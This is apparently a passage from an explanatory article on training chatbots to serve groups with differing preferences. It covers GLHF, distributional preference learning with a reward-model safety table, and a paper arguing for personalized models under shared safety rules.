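This is a stronger guarantee than minimizing the largest training loss of any group, as an earlier method called Group Robust Preference Optimization does. Suppose one group splits evenly on every comparison, so its average loss can't fall below 0.69. Another group has a loss of 0.6 but could reach 0.2. Minimizing the largest loss doesn't reward lowering the second group's loss, although that group has much more to gain.

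For a single prompt with four responses and six groups, GLHF's formula calls for about 1.9 million comparisons under the paper's limit on drift. That many would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed mix beats what a 10% minority receives by more than 55% to 45%.

In practice, GLHF did well with far less data. In the coffee test, which used ratings from only about 3,400 people, it cut the worst-served group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. The test covered six overlapping groups, one made up of everyone and the others defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. GLHF had the lowest distortion in all six.

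Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12. Pooled training therefore left the worst-served group worse off than no training at all, even though it raised the population average. In a similar test, an AI model simulated people with 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. GLHF scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36, but choosing at random scored 1.74, partly because two of the answers were wrong.

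The coffee test somewhat favors GLHF because the team chose the groups after looking at a tenth of the ratings, partly to find groups with unusual tastes. But it is stronger evidence than the simulations because the ratings came from real people.

There is less evidence from real people rating chatbots. LoRe improved predictions of individuals' choices on PRISM, but that result doesn't show whether a chatbot trained this way would serve any group better.

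### Predicting a spread of scores

If a company has no rater IDs and no named groups, it can still try to find out which responses divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. One version predicts an average μ and a spread σ. It replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

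where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. The other version assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced scores.

Suppose A's average score is one point higher than B's. If both have a spread of 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If B's spread is 2 instead, A wins only 69% of the time. A divisive response's win rate is therefore closer to 50% than its average score would suggest, whether it usually wins or usually loses. DPL can estimate the spread from anonymous votes by finding this pattern across many comparisons.

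The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, because the same vote share can come from raters who disagree or from raters who are unsure. DPL also assumes that the two scores in a comparison are independent, but one rater judges both responses, and someone who likes one long response will probably like another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without giving the reward models the instruction behind each comparison. The version of DPL that predicts an average and a spread for each response's score attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses when trained only on helpfulness labels, and 77% when trained only on harmlessness labels. This fell to 53% on the combined data, so DPL had detected that something outside the text affected the labels.

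The team then used DPL to score responses more cautiously. They replaced each response's average score with the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, which is μ − 2.33σ for a bell curve with average μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. A refusal with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5 then scores −0.2. A detailed but harmful answer with an average of 1.5 and a spread of 2 scores −3.2, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower average.

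The table shows how often each reward model preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
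| DPL, average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, list of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL alone made the reward model slightly less safe. The improvement came from using the spread to avoid disputed answers, which cut the preference for unsafe answers by up to half but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. The experiments tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them, and the hidden factor was the labeling instruction rather than a group of raters.

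Caution can also hurt minorities. In the college example, the Pell Grant information is divisive, so a cautious reward model would give it a lower score. DPL is therefore most useful for flagging responses for human review, a use that Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend. Automatic caution makes sense only where the company already knows that the disputed responses are likely to be dangerous.

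### Should every user get a personal model?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for adapting chatbots to individuals. Pooled training fits the model to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want more caveats, the pooled model learns to be direct. Someone who wants more caveats may also be in the minority on formality and on detail, and these mismatches add up. If the split is 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated traits, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three.

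Gârbacea claims that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. The paper cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text tasks. But personalization can make predictions worse when data are scarce. In the test of EM-DPO on four countries, the separate models predicted Indonesian and Mexican choices slightly less well than the pooled model did.

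Scarce data is also the first of several practical objections. Gârbacea replies that new methods can adapt to a person from a few examples, and that a chatbot can ask questions when it is unsure. This seems plausible for simple preferences such as response length or tone, but less convincing for rare values, because a company needs data from other people who share those values to learn what they imply for a new prompt.

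Storage is a smaller problem. At two bytes per parameter, a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, which is manageable for four groups but not for a billion users. Companies can instead store a small set of extra parameters for each person, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these sets from one graphics processor. LoRe needs even less storage, at most 50 numbers per person in the versions tested. However, LoRe only scores responses, so the chatbot would have to write several and show the user the highest-scoring one.

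The groups may be artifacts of the algorithm or of how people answered. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously, but defend distinct types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data. Mistaking an artifact for a real preference is less serious for a personalized chatbot than for MaxMin, where an error about one group changes the chatbot for everybody. If a company personalizes its chatbot and mistakes a hurried rater for someone who prefers long answers, only that person gets long answers, and they can ask for shorter ones.

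Personal profiles also create new dangers, because a chatbot that knows someone's values and weak points could manipulate them or show them only what they already believe. Gârbacea replies that pooled models also influence people, by making them more alike, and cites a finding that heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This finding shows that pooling has a drawback, but not that companies can control the risk of manipulation.

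Safety rules are the clearest case for a common standard, and Gârbacea doesn't want to personalize them. The paper proposes three categories:

- **Free to vary:** style, tone, length, format and level of expertise.
- **Free to vary with safeguards:** value-laden or sensitive topics, and conversations with vulnerable people.
- **The same for everyone:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people.

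The middle category is the hardest, because it contains many of the disagreements that matter most. A religious user and a secular one might reasonably get different replies about grief. It is less obvious whether a chatbot should adapt its account of a disputed moral question to each user's existing views.

Somebody also has to set the boundaries, which apply to everyone. Gârbacea suggests an open process whose results people can challenge, much as legal systems set common rules for people with different values. Personalization can spare a company from deciding whose preferences should count for tone and length, but the company still has to decide this for its safety rules.
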